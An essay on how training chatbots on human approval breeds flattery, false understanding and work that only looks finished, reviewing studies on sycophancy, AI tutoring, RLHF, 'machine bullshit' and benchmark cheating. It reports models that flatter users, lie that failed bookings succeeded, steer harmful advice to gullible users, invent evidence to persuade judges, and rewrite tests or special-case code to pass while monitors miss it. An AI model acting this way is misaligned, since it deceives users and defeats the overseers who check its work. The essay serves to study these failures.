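A chatbot can still do some of the useful things that friends do. It can let someone finish a story, remember what she said about the rent and tell her that a plan won't work. Approval training can make it better or worse at each of these, and is most likely to harm its candour.

### Why candour costs twice

A candid adviser first has to find the problem and then has to accept that the user may not like hearing about it. Suppose that immediate praise earns a rating of 0.80. Checking the accounts costs 0.10 and turns up a serious flaw in half of all plans. Users rate bad news at 0.65, and praise still earns 0.80 if the plan is sound. An adviser who checks then earns on average

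$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.65 - 0.10 = 0.625.$$

Flattery leads by 0.175, of which 0.10 comes from the work of checking and 0.075 from the lower ratings that bad news receives. If better technology removes the work of checking, flattery still leads by 0.075. If the adviser also gets better at checking and finds real flaws in 80% of plans, the lead grows to 0.12. In the earlier example of the 20-minute task, honest work could catch up by becoming more reliable, but here greater skill lowers the adviser's ratings because it produces more bad news.

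Training on human approval can still favour candour if users like hearing about flaws, as some do, or if they rate the response after a warning in it has come true.

Flatterers can also imitate candour, as Plutarch, a Greek essayist of the first and second centuries, described in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (translated in 1927). His flatterer complains about badly placed furniture or an untidy haircut, but keeps quiet when a man neglects his children or squanders his money. Plutarch compares this to using a surgeon's lancet to trim the hair and nails of a patient with tumours. In another translation of the essay, *How to know a flatterer from a friend*, the flatterer adds a little severity to his praise to keep it from becoming sickening, as a cook adds a sharp sauce to rich meat.

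Developers who try to reward candour may end up rewarding trivial criticism. If raters give credit for pointing out any weakness, a chatbot can earn it by objecting to the menu font in a restaurant plan. Plutarch advised testing a friend before the need arises, as people test a coin. A user can test a chatbot this way by showing it a plan with a serious flaw that she already knows about.

### How people rated agreement

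*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people. It studies social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions or self-image and may even contradict her to do so. For instance, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, the model may reply that she did what was right for her.

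They tested 11 models, including systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average. The test had three sets of material:

| Material | Number | How often the models affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more than people, who did so in 39% of cases |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
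| Statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues report each model's difference from the 39% baseline, so the 48% is probably a gap in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The rates count only replies that clearly affirmed the action or clearly did not. This left a median of 885 replies per model for the requests for advice and 1,432 for the harmful acts, far fewer than the number of queries.

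The people in the comparison were also mostly strangers. A stranger on Reddit loses nothing by calling someone selfish, whereas a friend might put it more gently or take their side. So the comparison doesn't show that chatbots flatter people more than friends do.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows the effect of sycophancy. The last four rows are in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

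| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, varied tone | Imagined quarrel, varied source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

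Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic models 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After a non-sycophantic reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". The flattery was a counterfeit of candour in the strict sense, because participants took it for candid advice. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants may not have noticed that anything was missing.

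Warmth seems to have caused little of the harm. The first experiment compared a warm, human-like tone with a neutral one, and tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that the adviser in the restaurant example could have stayed warm and still mentioned the rent.

The experiments lacked a neutral condition, so criticism may account for part of the difference. People who have just heard that they behaved badly may apologise more than they would have without any advice. Cheng and colleagues found neutral replies hard to create because participants often took them as agreement. The researchers also measured what people intended to do after a single session, which may differ from what they did when they next saw the other person.

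### When the ratings train the model

The live chat gives an idea of how large a reward gap flattery can produce. A difference of 0.46 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a reference model sides with users in 39% of cases, as people did, and that developers train it on such ratings with a KL penalty of 0.033. The odds of siding with the user become

$$\frac{0.39}{0.61} \times e^{0.077/0.033} \approx 6.6,$$

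which is a share of about 87%. A preference of less than half a point could therefore explain the whole difference between people and models on the general requests for advice. This doesn't show that it does explain it. Developers' penalties and reward scales vary, and a reference model may be more agreeable than people are to begin with.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly on the reactions of users played by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that initially behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. In each round, they trained it towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour. It told a chef recovering from addiction that a little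 heroin would help him through a difficult evening, and encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of essential medication.

In another scenario, users asked the model to book a table or a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error message and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Admitting the failure would have taken no more work, so the lower rating was enough to discourage honesty.

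Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only 2% of users reward harmful advice. The model could read notes about each user's history and character, and it learned to give the harmful advice only to that 2%. In one comparison, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. One was described in the notes as independent, and the model praised him for facing the problem. The other was described as gullible, and the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

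Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Scores on standard sycophancy tests also often changed little.

The remedies helped only partly. In the conversations that resembled therapy, adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data, though it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. For example, when a ticket system failed, it suggested that a film festival might be tiring for a user who was worried about subtitles.

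The simulated users rewarded bad advice because Williams and colleagues had instructed them to. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit such users, but it does not show how many real users are like them.

OpenAI encountered a milder problem with real users. It released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and withdrew it within days after people complained about its flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company wrote that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

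*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but trial users liked it and OpenAI released it. Both groups may have been right. One compliment can be pleasant, and a user who rates a single reply has no reason to mark it down. The problem becomes obvious when the same model calls every idea brilliant. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The update combined several changes, though, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up button contributed.

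None of these studies measures how hard it is to produce a flattering reply or a candid one. The results support the prediction that training on approval leads to counterfeits, but they don't show that this happens because counterfeits are easier to produce.

### Comfort from a machine

Someone who can't sleep after a funeral may talk to a chatbot at 3 a.m. and feel better. She may know that no person is replying. One objection to calling this a counterfeit is that she wanted comfort and got it. People also find comfort in dogs and novels, and nobody calls a novel a counterfeit friend. On this view, comfort from a machine is a different kind of good from friendship, and it becomes a counterfeit only if someone mistakes it for friendship.

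The definition of a counterfeit supports the objection, because a counterfeit has to pass for a good that it is not. Kirk and colleagues go further and argue that the significance of a relationship between a person and an AI system depends mainly on how the person perceives it. They consider it "largely irrelevant" whether the system feels anything in return, and point out that one-sided attachments between people also affect behaviour and well-being. Their argument is compatible with the view that friendship requires care on both sides, since a relationship can matter a great deal to someone without being a friendship.

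People may form such an attachment even when they know they are talking to a program. Kirk and colleagues retell the story of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether this knowledge protects people's judgement. In their second experiment, an AI system wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that theirs came from a person and others that it came from AI. Those who thought it came from AI trusted it less and rated it lower. But the effect of sycophancy on how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends was not significantly weaker. The experiment used one reply to an imagined quarrel, so it can't show what happens over months with an AI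 companion.

The result limits the objection without refuting it. The woman after the funeral isn't asking whether she behaved well, so the comfort can be genuine. But if a man wants comfort after a quarrel with his brother, the chatbot may comfort him by telling him he was right. Even if he knows the chatbot isn't his friend, he may then put off calling his brother.

Comfort may also relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely in the long run. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala built a simulation in which loneliness changes over time and harm accumulates with repeated short-term comfort. Agents trained to maximize engagement provided immediate relief but did not improve the underlying loneliness. The simulation assumes that repeated comfort does harm, so its results show what would follow from that assumption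 but are not evidence for it.

Kirk and colleagues cite mixed accounts from users. Some say an AI companion eases their loneliness, and its support may even help prevent suicide. Others become dependent in ways that resemble an unhealthy relationship with a person. These accounts can't show how the same people would have felt without the chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign some people an AI companion and follow everyone for months, recording how lonely they feel and how much time they spend with other people.

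The effect of an hour with a chatbot depends partly on what it replaces. A first-term student might otherwise have spent it with the people down the corridor, and 200 such hours could have made one of them a close friend. A housebound widower with no visitors might have spent it alone, and if the conversation cheers him up enough to ring his sister, it may bring them closer.

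## Understanding and the feeling of understanding

Understanding something means grasping how its parts relate well enough to use that knowledge. A woman who understands her restaurant's accounts can work out what a rent increase would do to her profit, even if nobody has shown her that calculation. The feeling of understanding is the sense that everything is now clear. People can have that feeling after a smooth explanation and then get stuck on the first new question. They can also solve a problem correctly while still feeling confused.

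Understanding is easier to test than friendship, because a teacher can set an exam next week. A machine also has a better chance of helping someone gain real understanding than real friendship, because a pupil can learn fractions from a tutor that doesn't care about her.

It is less clear whether the effort of learning is an essential part of understanding. If someone woke up able to do every sum in the accounts and explain each step, she would understand them as well as someone who had studied for a month. This suggests that effort is only a means to understanding, and that a better method could remove some of it. But people may be able to learn some things only by working through problems themselves. A tutor can make someone feel within minutes that they understand those things, but they won't understand them until they have worked through the problems.

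### Lectures that feel clear

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared active instruction with lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors in large introductory university physics courses. The researchers assigned students at random, both methods used the same content and handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade anyone that either method was better. Each student took part in one class of each kind, according to Meristem's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning*. Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less.

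According to The Hechinger Report, some students said in interviews that the active classes felt "disjointed". They disliked the frequent switches between group work and feedback, and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that the struggle is a sign of deep learning. They compare a fluent lecture to a treatment that makes patients feel they are being cured.

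The lecture saves the students work, and the students fill in the survey. It may not save the teacher any, since a good lecture may take longer to prepare than a group exercise. Similarly, a chatbot's demanding exercise may get lower ratings than a smooth explanation because it is harder for the learner, even if both take the same amount of computation. This can happen even if developers don't penalize the model for length or time.

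A survey gives a rough idea of how large the difference in ratings might be. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. Suppose that a developer trains a tutor on this question alone, with 1 point for agreement and 0 otherwise. The reward gap is then 0.095. If the tutor starts out lecturing half the time and the KL penalty is 0.033, as in the earlier example of flattery, the odds of lecturing become

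$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times e^{0.095/0.033} \approx 18,$$

which is a share of about 95%. The survey compared existing classes, though, so differences between teachers or students may account for part of the gap.

Unlike the physics students, medical students in a randomized trial reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. They also enjoyed the active sessions more and wanted all their courses taught that way. The paper suggests that the subject may explain the difference, or that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. Training a tutor on these students' ratings would favour the active method.

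### Practice with the answers at hand

A chatbot can remove even more of the learner's work than a lecturer can, because it can do the exercises too. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered about fifty mathematics classes over four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. A third group had no AI. All three groups then took a test without AI.

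| System | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

KQED reports that students who practised alone matched the scores of GPT Tutor users on the later test. Bastani and colleagues describe the harm as "largely mitigated".

Practice grades would have been a poor guide for a school deciding whether to buy either system. They made GPT Base look helpful when it did harm, and GPT Tutor look very effective when it made little difference to test results. They did rank GPT Tutor above GPT Base, as the test did. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

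The experiment supports the claim that learners can fail to notice gaps in their understanding. It can't show that training on approval would lead a system to exploit this, because it didn't train either system on the students' approval.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". It was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The second experiment was similar but began with a short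 test without AI. The table shows the results for the last three problems in each of these two experiments. The final column is what remains after subtracting correct answers and skips.

| Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| First experiment, no AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Second experiment, AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second experiment, no AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |

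The second experiment is more reliable because it excluded similar shares of both groups. In the first, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who failed a simple attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People with AI could easily solve three, so weak participants mostly stayed in that group. They removed 6 of 191 people with AI and 43 of 163 without it. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on the opening test instead. The gap in correct answers fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

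Participants in the second experiment also described how they had used the assistant. Those who mostly asked for answers, 61% of the group, later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had it. Since both had practised without AI, this suggests that how people used the assistant depended partly on what they were like to begin with, so asking for hints instead of answers may not fully explain the higher score. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

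A session of about 15 minutes on fractions, which most adults learned at school, is also a better test of willingness to keep trying than of understanding something new. Some participants may have been annoyed when they lost the help.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment that came closer to testing new learning. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to do a learning task with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and those who delegated the work to it scored lowest. The AI users gave up some understanding without finishing the original task significantly faster.

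*The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers' AI Readiness* found something similar without random assignment. Trainee chemistry teachers who used AI without guidance improved at designing lessons, but did worse than those who learned in the traditional way.

Ordinary school marks are harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that students score much higher on assignments where they can use AI than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the paper doesn't attribute the gap to AI.

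One objection is that many people who ask for an answer don't want to understand it. A cook who needs three quarters of two thirds of a cup wants to know that it is half a cup, and loses nothing if she can't do the calculation next week. An answer is a counterfeit of understanding only if someone mistakes it for understanding, as the overconfident students in Turkey seem to have done. A rating of that single reply may not show whether the rater was the cook or a pupil with an exam on Friday.

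### Persuading people who had three minutes

None of these experiments trained a model on what people believed they had understood. The experiment by Wen and colleagues came closer, because it used RLHF to train models on imitations of human judgement and then had people judge the models' answers from before and after the training. 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork judged answers to 250 questions about stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged answers to 250 programming questions, with ten minutes for each.

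The experiment had three set-ups. Two used the stories, but with different reward models. Wen and colleagues trained one on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. The third set-up used programs and rewarded passing the two easiest tests. In the table, approval is the rise in the share of outputs that judges accepted. The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

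| Set-up | Approval | Judges' errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of them. Each question about a story had two possible answers, so the judges in the first row made more errors after training than they would have by guessing at random.

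The arguments had become harder to see through. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. The judges had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540).

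Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### A model that could seldom be right

The experiment had more serious flaws than the paper had made clear. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on the experiment. When the researchers re-ran the version with stories and the general reward model, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The researchers went through the code to find out why.

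The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and in about 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not. A model that answered correctly whenever it could and guessed the rest of the time would have been right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing alone. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded.

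The programming task had a milder version of the issue. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check.

The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The original team considered the reward models' flaws part of the design, because real-life judges also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues answered that judges in the earlier work had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper had not mentioned these restrictions.

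The defence is reasonable for the reward model, because the argument about approval assumes a judge who can't check. It works less well for the shortened stories given to the model, because a judge may be unable to check an answer even when the model has the full story.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, although the training curves in their appendix show a rise from 36% to 70%. The reward now rose along with accuracy.

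The contrast fits the argument that models learn to persuade when persuading is easier than being right. In the original experiment, the model had no way to find out how most of the stories ended, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise its score. The models that El and Zou trained to sell a product they could not change were in much the same position. Once the model could find the right answer, it learned to do so more often. But the reward model now had access to the story too, so the result doesn't show whether the model improved because it could find the right answer or because the reward model had become harder to fool.

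Another test by Chandna and colleagues fits the argument less well. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions, but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but reward hacking did not return. This suggests that it isn't enough for the model to be seldom able to answer correctly and for the reward model to be unable to check.

That result depends partly on how Chandna and colleagues defined reward hacking. They counted a run if the reward rose while accuracy fell. In the original experiment, accuracy fell only from about 52% to 50%, so a small difference in accuracy can decide whether a run counts. If accuracy stays flat while arguments become more convincing, the run doesn't count, but people may still accept more wrong answers. Testing this would require human judges, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of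 the original study.

The re-examination also repeated only one of the three set-ups, because each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days. The programming result may be more reliable than the others, since most of the problem descriptions were complete. The judges in the original study did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained. This shows that a model can learn to persuade people when the training gives it little chance to be right, but it no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed against Grue_Slinky's objection that the scenario had left no visible signs.

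Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they question how often models act on those incentives in standard training, which uses paid annotators' ratings.

### Claims that ignore the facts

A model that has never seen the end of a story can't tell the judge how it ends, but *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined models that sometimes did have the relevant fact. The title draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to say the opposite, a bullshitter can ignore it.

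In their main experiment, a model advised a shopper who could see only the prices of three products. The shopper wanted a particular feature, such as support for 5G, and the researchers varied what the model knew about whether the cheapest product had it. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often each version claimed the product had the feature.

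| What the model knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the model had no information about the feature, the odds that it would claim the feature was present rose about 21-fold. In the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, a reward gap only three times the penalty would produce that increase.

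Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the facts or had stopped reporting them. They estimated its belief $p$ that a statement was true from the probabilities it gave in a multiple-choice question, and recorded its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

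Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief when it claims a statement is true, $\mu_0$ is its average belief when it claims a statement is false, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of "true" claims. Suppose half the claims are "true" and $\sigma$ is 0.3. If the two averages are 0.8 and 0.3, claims follow beliefs closely and the index is 0.17. If the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, the index is 0.83. A consistent liar would score close to 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, but in reverse.

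RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than losing track of it. Meanwhile, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

The model also paltered, meaning it misled shoppers without saying anything false. An adviser palters, for example, by mentioning an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. Paltering became much more common after RLHF, and its estimated harm to shoppers' decisions nearly doubled. Checking each sentence against the facts would not reveal it.

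These results come mainly from one shopping task. On two other question sets, one about advice from AI assistants and one about politics, the study's four kinds of bullshit increased by only about 4 to 10%. Another language model did the labelling. It agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed among themselves about what counted as bullshit.

A false claim about a phone takes a model as much work as a true one, so saving effort can explain little of the change in the shopping task. Asking models to reason before they answered didn't solve the problem, and on the questions about advice it led GPT-4o-mini to use empty rhetoric and paltering more often. The false claims seem to have received higher ratings, just as flattery received higher ratings than candid advice.

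The shopper will find out about the phone when it arrives, and would probably give a lower rating then. Understanding may take much longer to test. A man who asks a chatbot why his grandfather's village emptied in the 1930s may get a fluent but wrong explanation, and repeat it to his children for years without meeting anyone who knows better.

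## Achievement and work that only looks finished

An achievement belongs to whoever brings it about, but many of the jobs people hand to AI systems only have to get done. A man who wants to write the history of his grandfather's village can't get that achievement from another person's book, however good it is. If he only wants to know why the village emptied, he loses nothing if somebody else has already done the research. Similarly, a developer who needs a working payment page would be delighted if a system built one in a second. If a system writes the man's book, he gets false credit for real work, whereas a developer who is told that a broken payment page is finished doesn't have the work at all.

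### What makes something an achievement

In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a blog post about her book *Achievement*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford gives running a marathon and writing a novel as examples of achievements. On her account, an achievement consists of a process and a product, such as the months of writing and the novel. The process must be difficult, and it must competently cause the product. The difficulty condition rules out tying a shoelace, at least for most adults, and the competence condition rules out windfalls. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) mentions a rich young man who gets a lucrative job at a hedge fund owned by his father's best friend. People find something phoney in his success.

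Von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, also treats the competence condition as a requirement that the achiever was not just lucky, and compares several ways of defining it. Success often involves both luck and skill. A football team that scores after a defender slips has had some luck, but it still needed skill to use the chance. If the opposing players kept slipping throughout the match, few people would praise the team for winning.

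The difficulty condition is more controversial. Bradford defends it on the perfectionist ground that exercising important human capacities is valuable, and difficult activity exercises the will. Critics reply that people have other capacities, some of which show best when there is no struggle. A pianist may play a sonata most beautifully on the night it feels easy. A defender can count her years of practice as part of the process, but that doesn't help with a prodigy who hardly practised. One rival account therefore replaces difficulty with the condition that the product test the limits of the person's capacities. Critics also complain that Bradford's account gives too little weight to the product. If difficulty has value in itself, a man who digs his cellar with a spoon seems to achieve more than a neighbour who uses a spade. Some people will accept this, since climbers choose to walk up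 mountains that have a cable car.

If an achievement must be difficult, then when a system does the work for someone, the result is not that person's achievement, however good it is. Even without the difficulty requirement, someone who types one sentence and receives a finished book has not achieved it, because they did not competently cause it. Whether achievement requires difficulty matters more when a system only helps, because help can make a task easier while leaving the person in charge of it.

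### A thesis written three ways

Suppose a history student has to write a thesis about a strike at a cotton mill. Working alone, she spends 600 hours on it, 150 of them on chores such as ordering documents and formatting footnotes. She spends the other 450 reading, working out an argument and writing.

With a system as her coach, the student hands over the 150 hours of chores and loses nothing that matters, because they were incidental. The system also points out that a wage ledger contradicts her third chapter, and she spends a week working out why. This hint is harder to classify because it saves her some difficult work, but a good supervisor might have given the same hint, and she still had to resolve the contradiction. If the system had also supplied the resolution, and then the main idea of the next chapter, less and less of the argument would be hers, though no particular hint would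 mark the point where the thesis stopped being her achievement.

Help from an AI system can let someone take on a harder project. If the system transcribes the ledgers of every mill in a county, a historian can compare thirty strikes instead of describing one. She may then work as hard as before and achieve more.

Finally, the system writes the whole thesis from her one-line request and she spends two hours reading it, so she has achieved almost nothing on either condition.

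A reader can check whether the quotations match the documents, whether the argument follows and whether another historian has already made it, but these checks don't show who did the work. The three theses could even match word for word, so even a thorough examination of the text may fail to tell them apart. An examiner may therefore be right to praise the thesis but still credit the student with work the student didn't do.

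An oral examination can catch a student who has barely read the thesis a system wrote for her, because she can't explain why it trusts a foreman's diary over the newspapers. But after two weeks of studying the text, she could understand the strike well enough to answer every question, and the examiners would take her for the author. The examination tests what she understands now, but whether the thesis is her achievement depends on how it was written. Dated drafts, or testimony from a supervisor who watched the argument change over a year, are better evidence of that.

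The student knows who wrote the third version. But after heavy coaching, she may be less sure of her share of the work and overestimate it, much as pupils in the tutoring experiments overestimated their learning.

The system uses more computation to write the thesis than to coach the student, since one question about a ledger is far shorter than a chapter. As with the physics lectures, the work saved is the student's. At midnight before a deadline, she will probably prefer the chapter. But a student who wants to have written the thesis herself may rate the question higher, so approval does not necessarily favour the system that takes over.

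### Programs that cannot honestly pass

A developer who delegates programming wants a program that follows its description, and nobody's personal achievement is at stake. Automatic tests usually check the program. Charm can't affect their results, so findings based on them don't carry over directly to human approval. But like human judges, the tests detect only part of what matters. Developers often keep some tests hidden, because a program written only to pass the visible tests will tend to fail the others.

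Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) exposed such programs in another way in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the other, they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. In the main experiments, they told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop to report any faulty test. A model could pass only by violating the description, so the ideal score was zero.

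The models cheated far more often on 349 repairs to real software projects than on 103 self-contained problems. When the expected answer in one test had been changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the self-contained problems. When the tests for the repairs contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely on the repairs that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 cases from it to classify. Some models cheated mostly by rewriting the tests, while others more often wrote code that produced the expected results without doing the job.

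Because honest success was impossible, these figures show how models behave when honest attempts fail, not whether they prefer cheating when honest work could succeed. In the main set-up, models also had to keep submitting after a failure. When Zhong and colleagues let them hand the task back to a person instead, GPT-5's cheating rate on the repair tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. On the self-contained problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate ranged from 92% to 1% depending on how the instructions were worded. The loosest instructions also told it to pass all the tests, so some of what counted as cheating there was obedience to one of two incompatible instructions.

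Zhong and colleagues then used two Claude models to read the records and identify the cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% on the repairs. In one case, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but a model kept it and cited compatibility with older software. The monitor accepted this plausible explanation. A monitor that reads arguments is closer to a human rater than a test is.

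### One model, three scores

Cheating also makes it hard to know what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different answers:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
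|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. If a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, four succeed by cheating and three fail, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

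METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Based on other test results, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so a buyer who trusted the 270-hour figure would probably have been badly misled.

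The problem was not new. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had described models that changed tests or scoring code to get higher scores. Later measurements vary widely:

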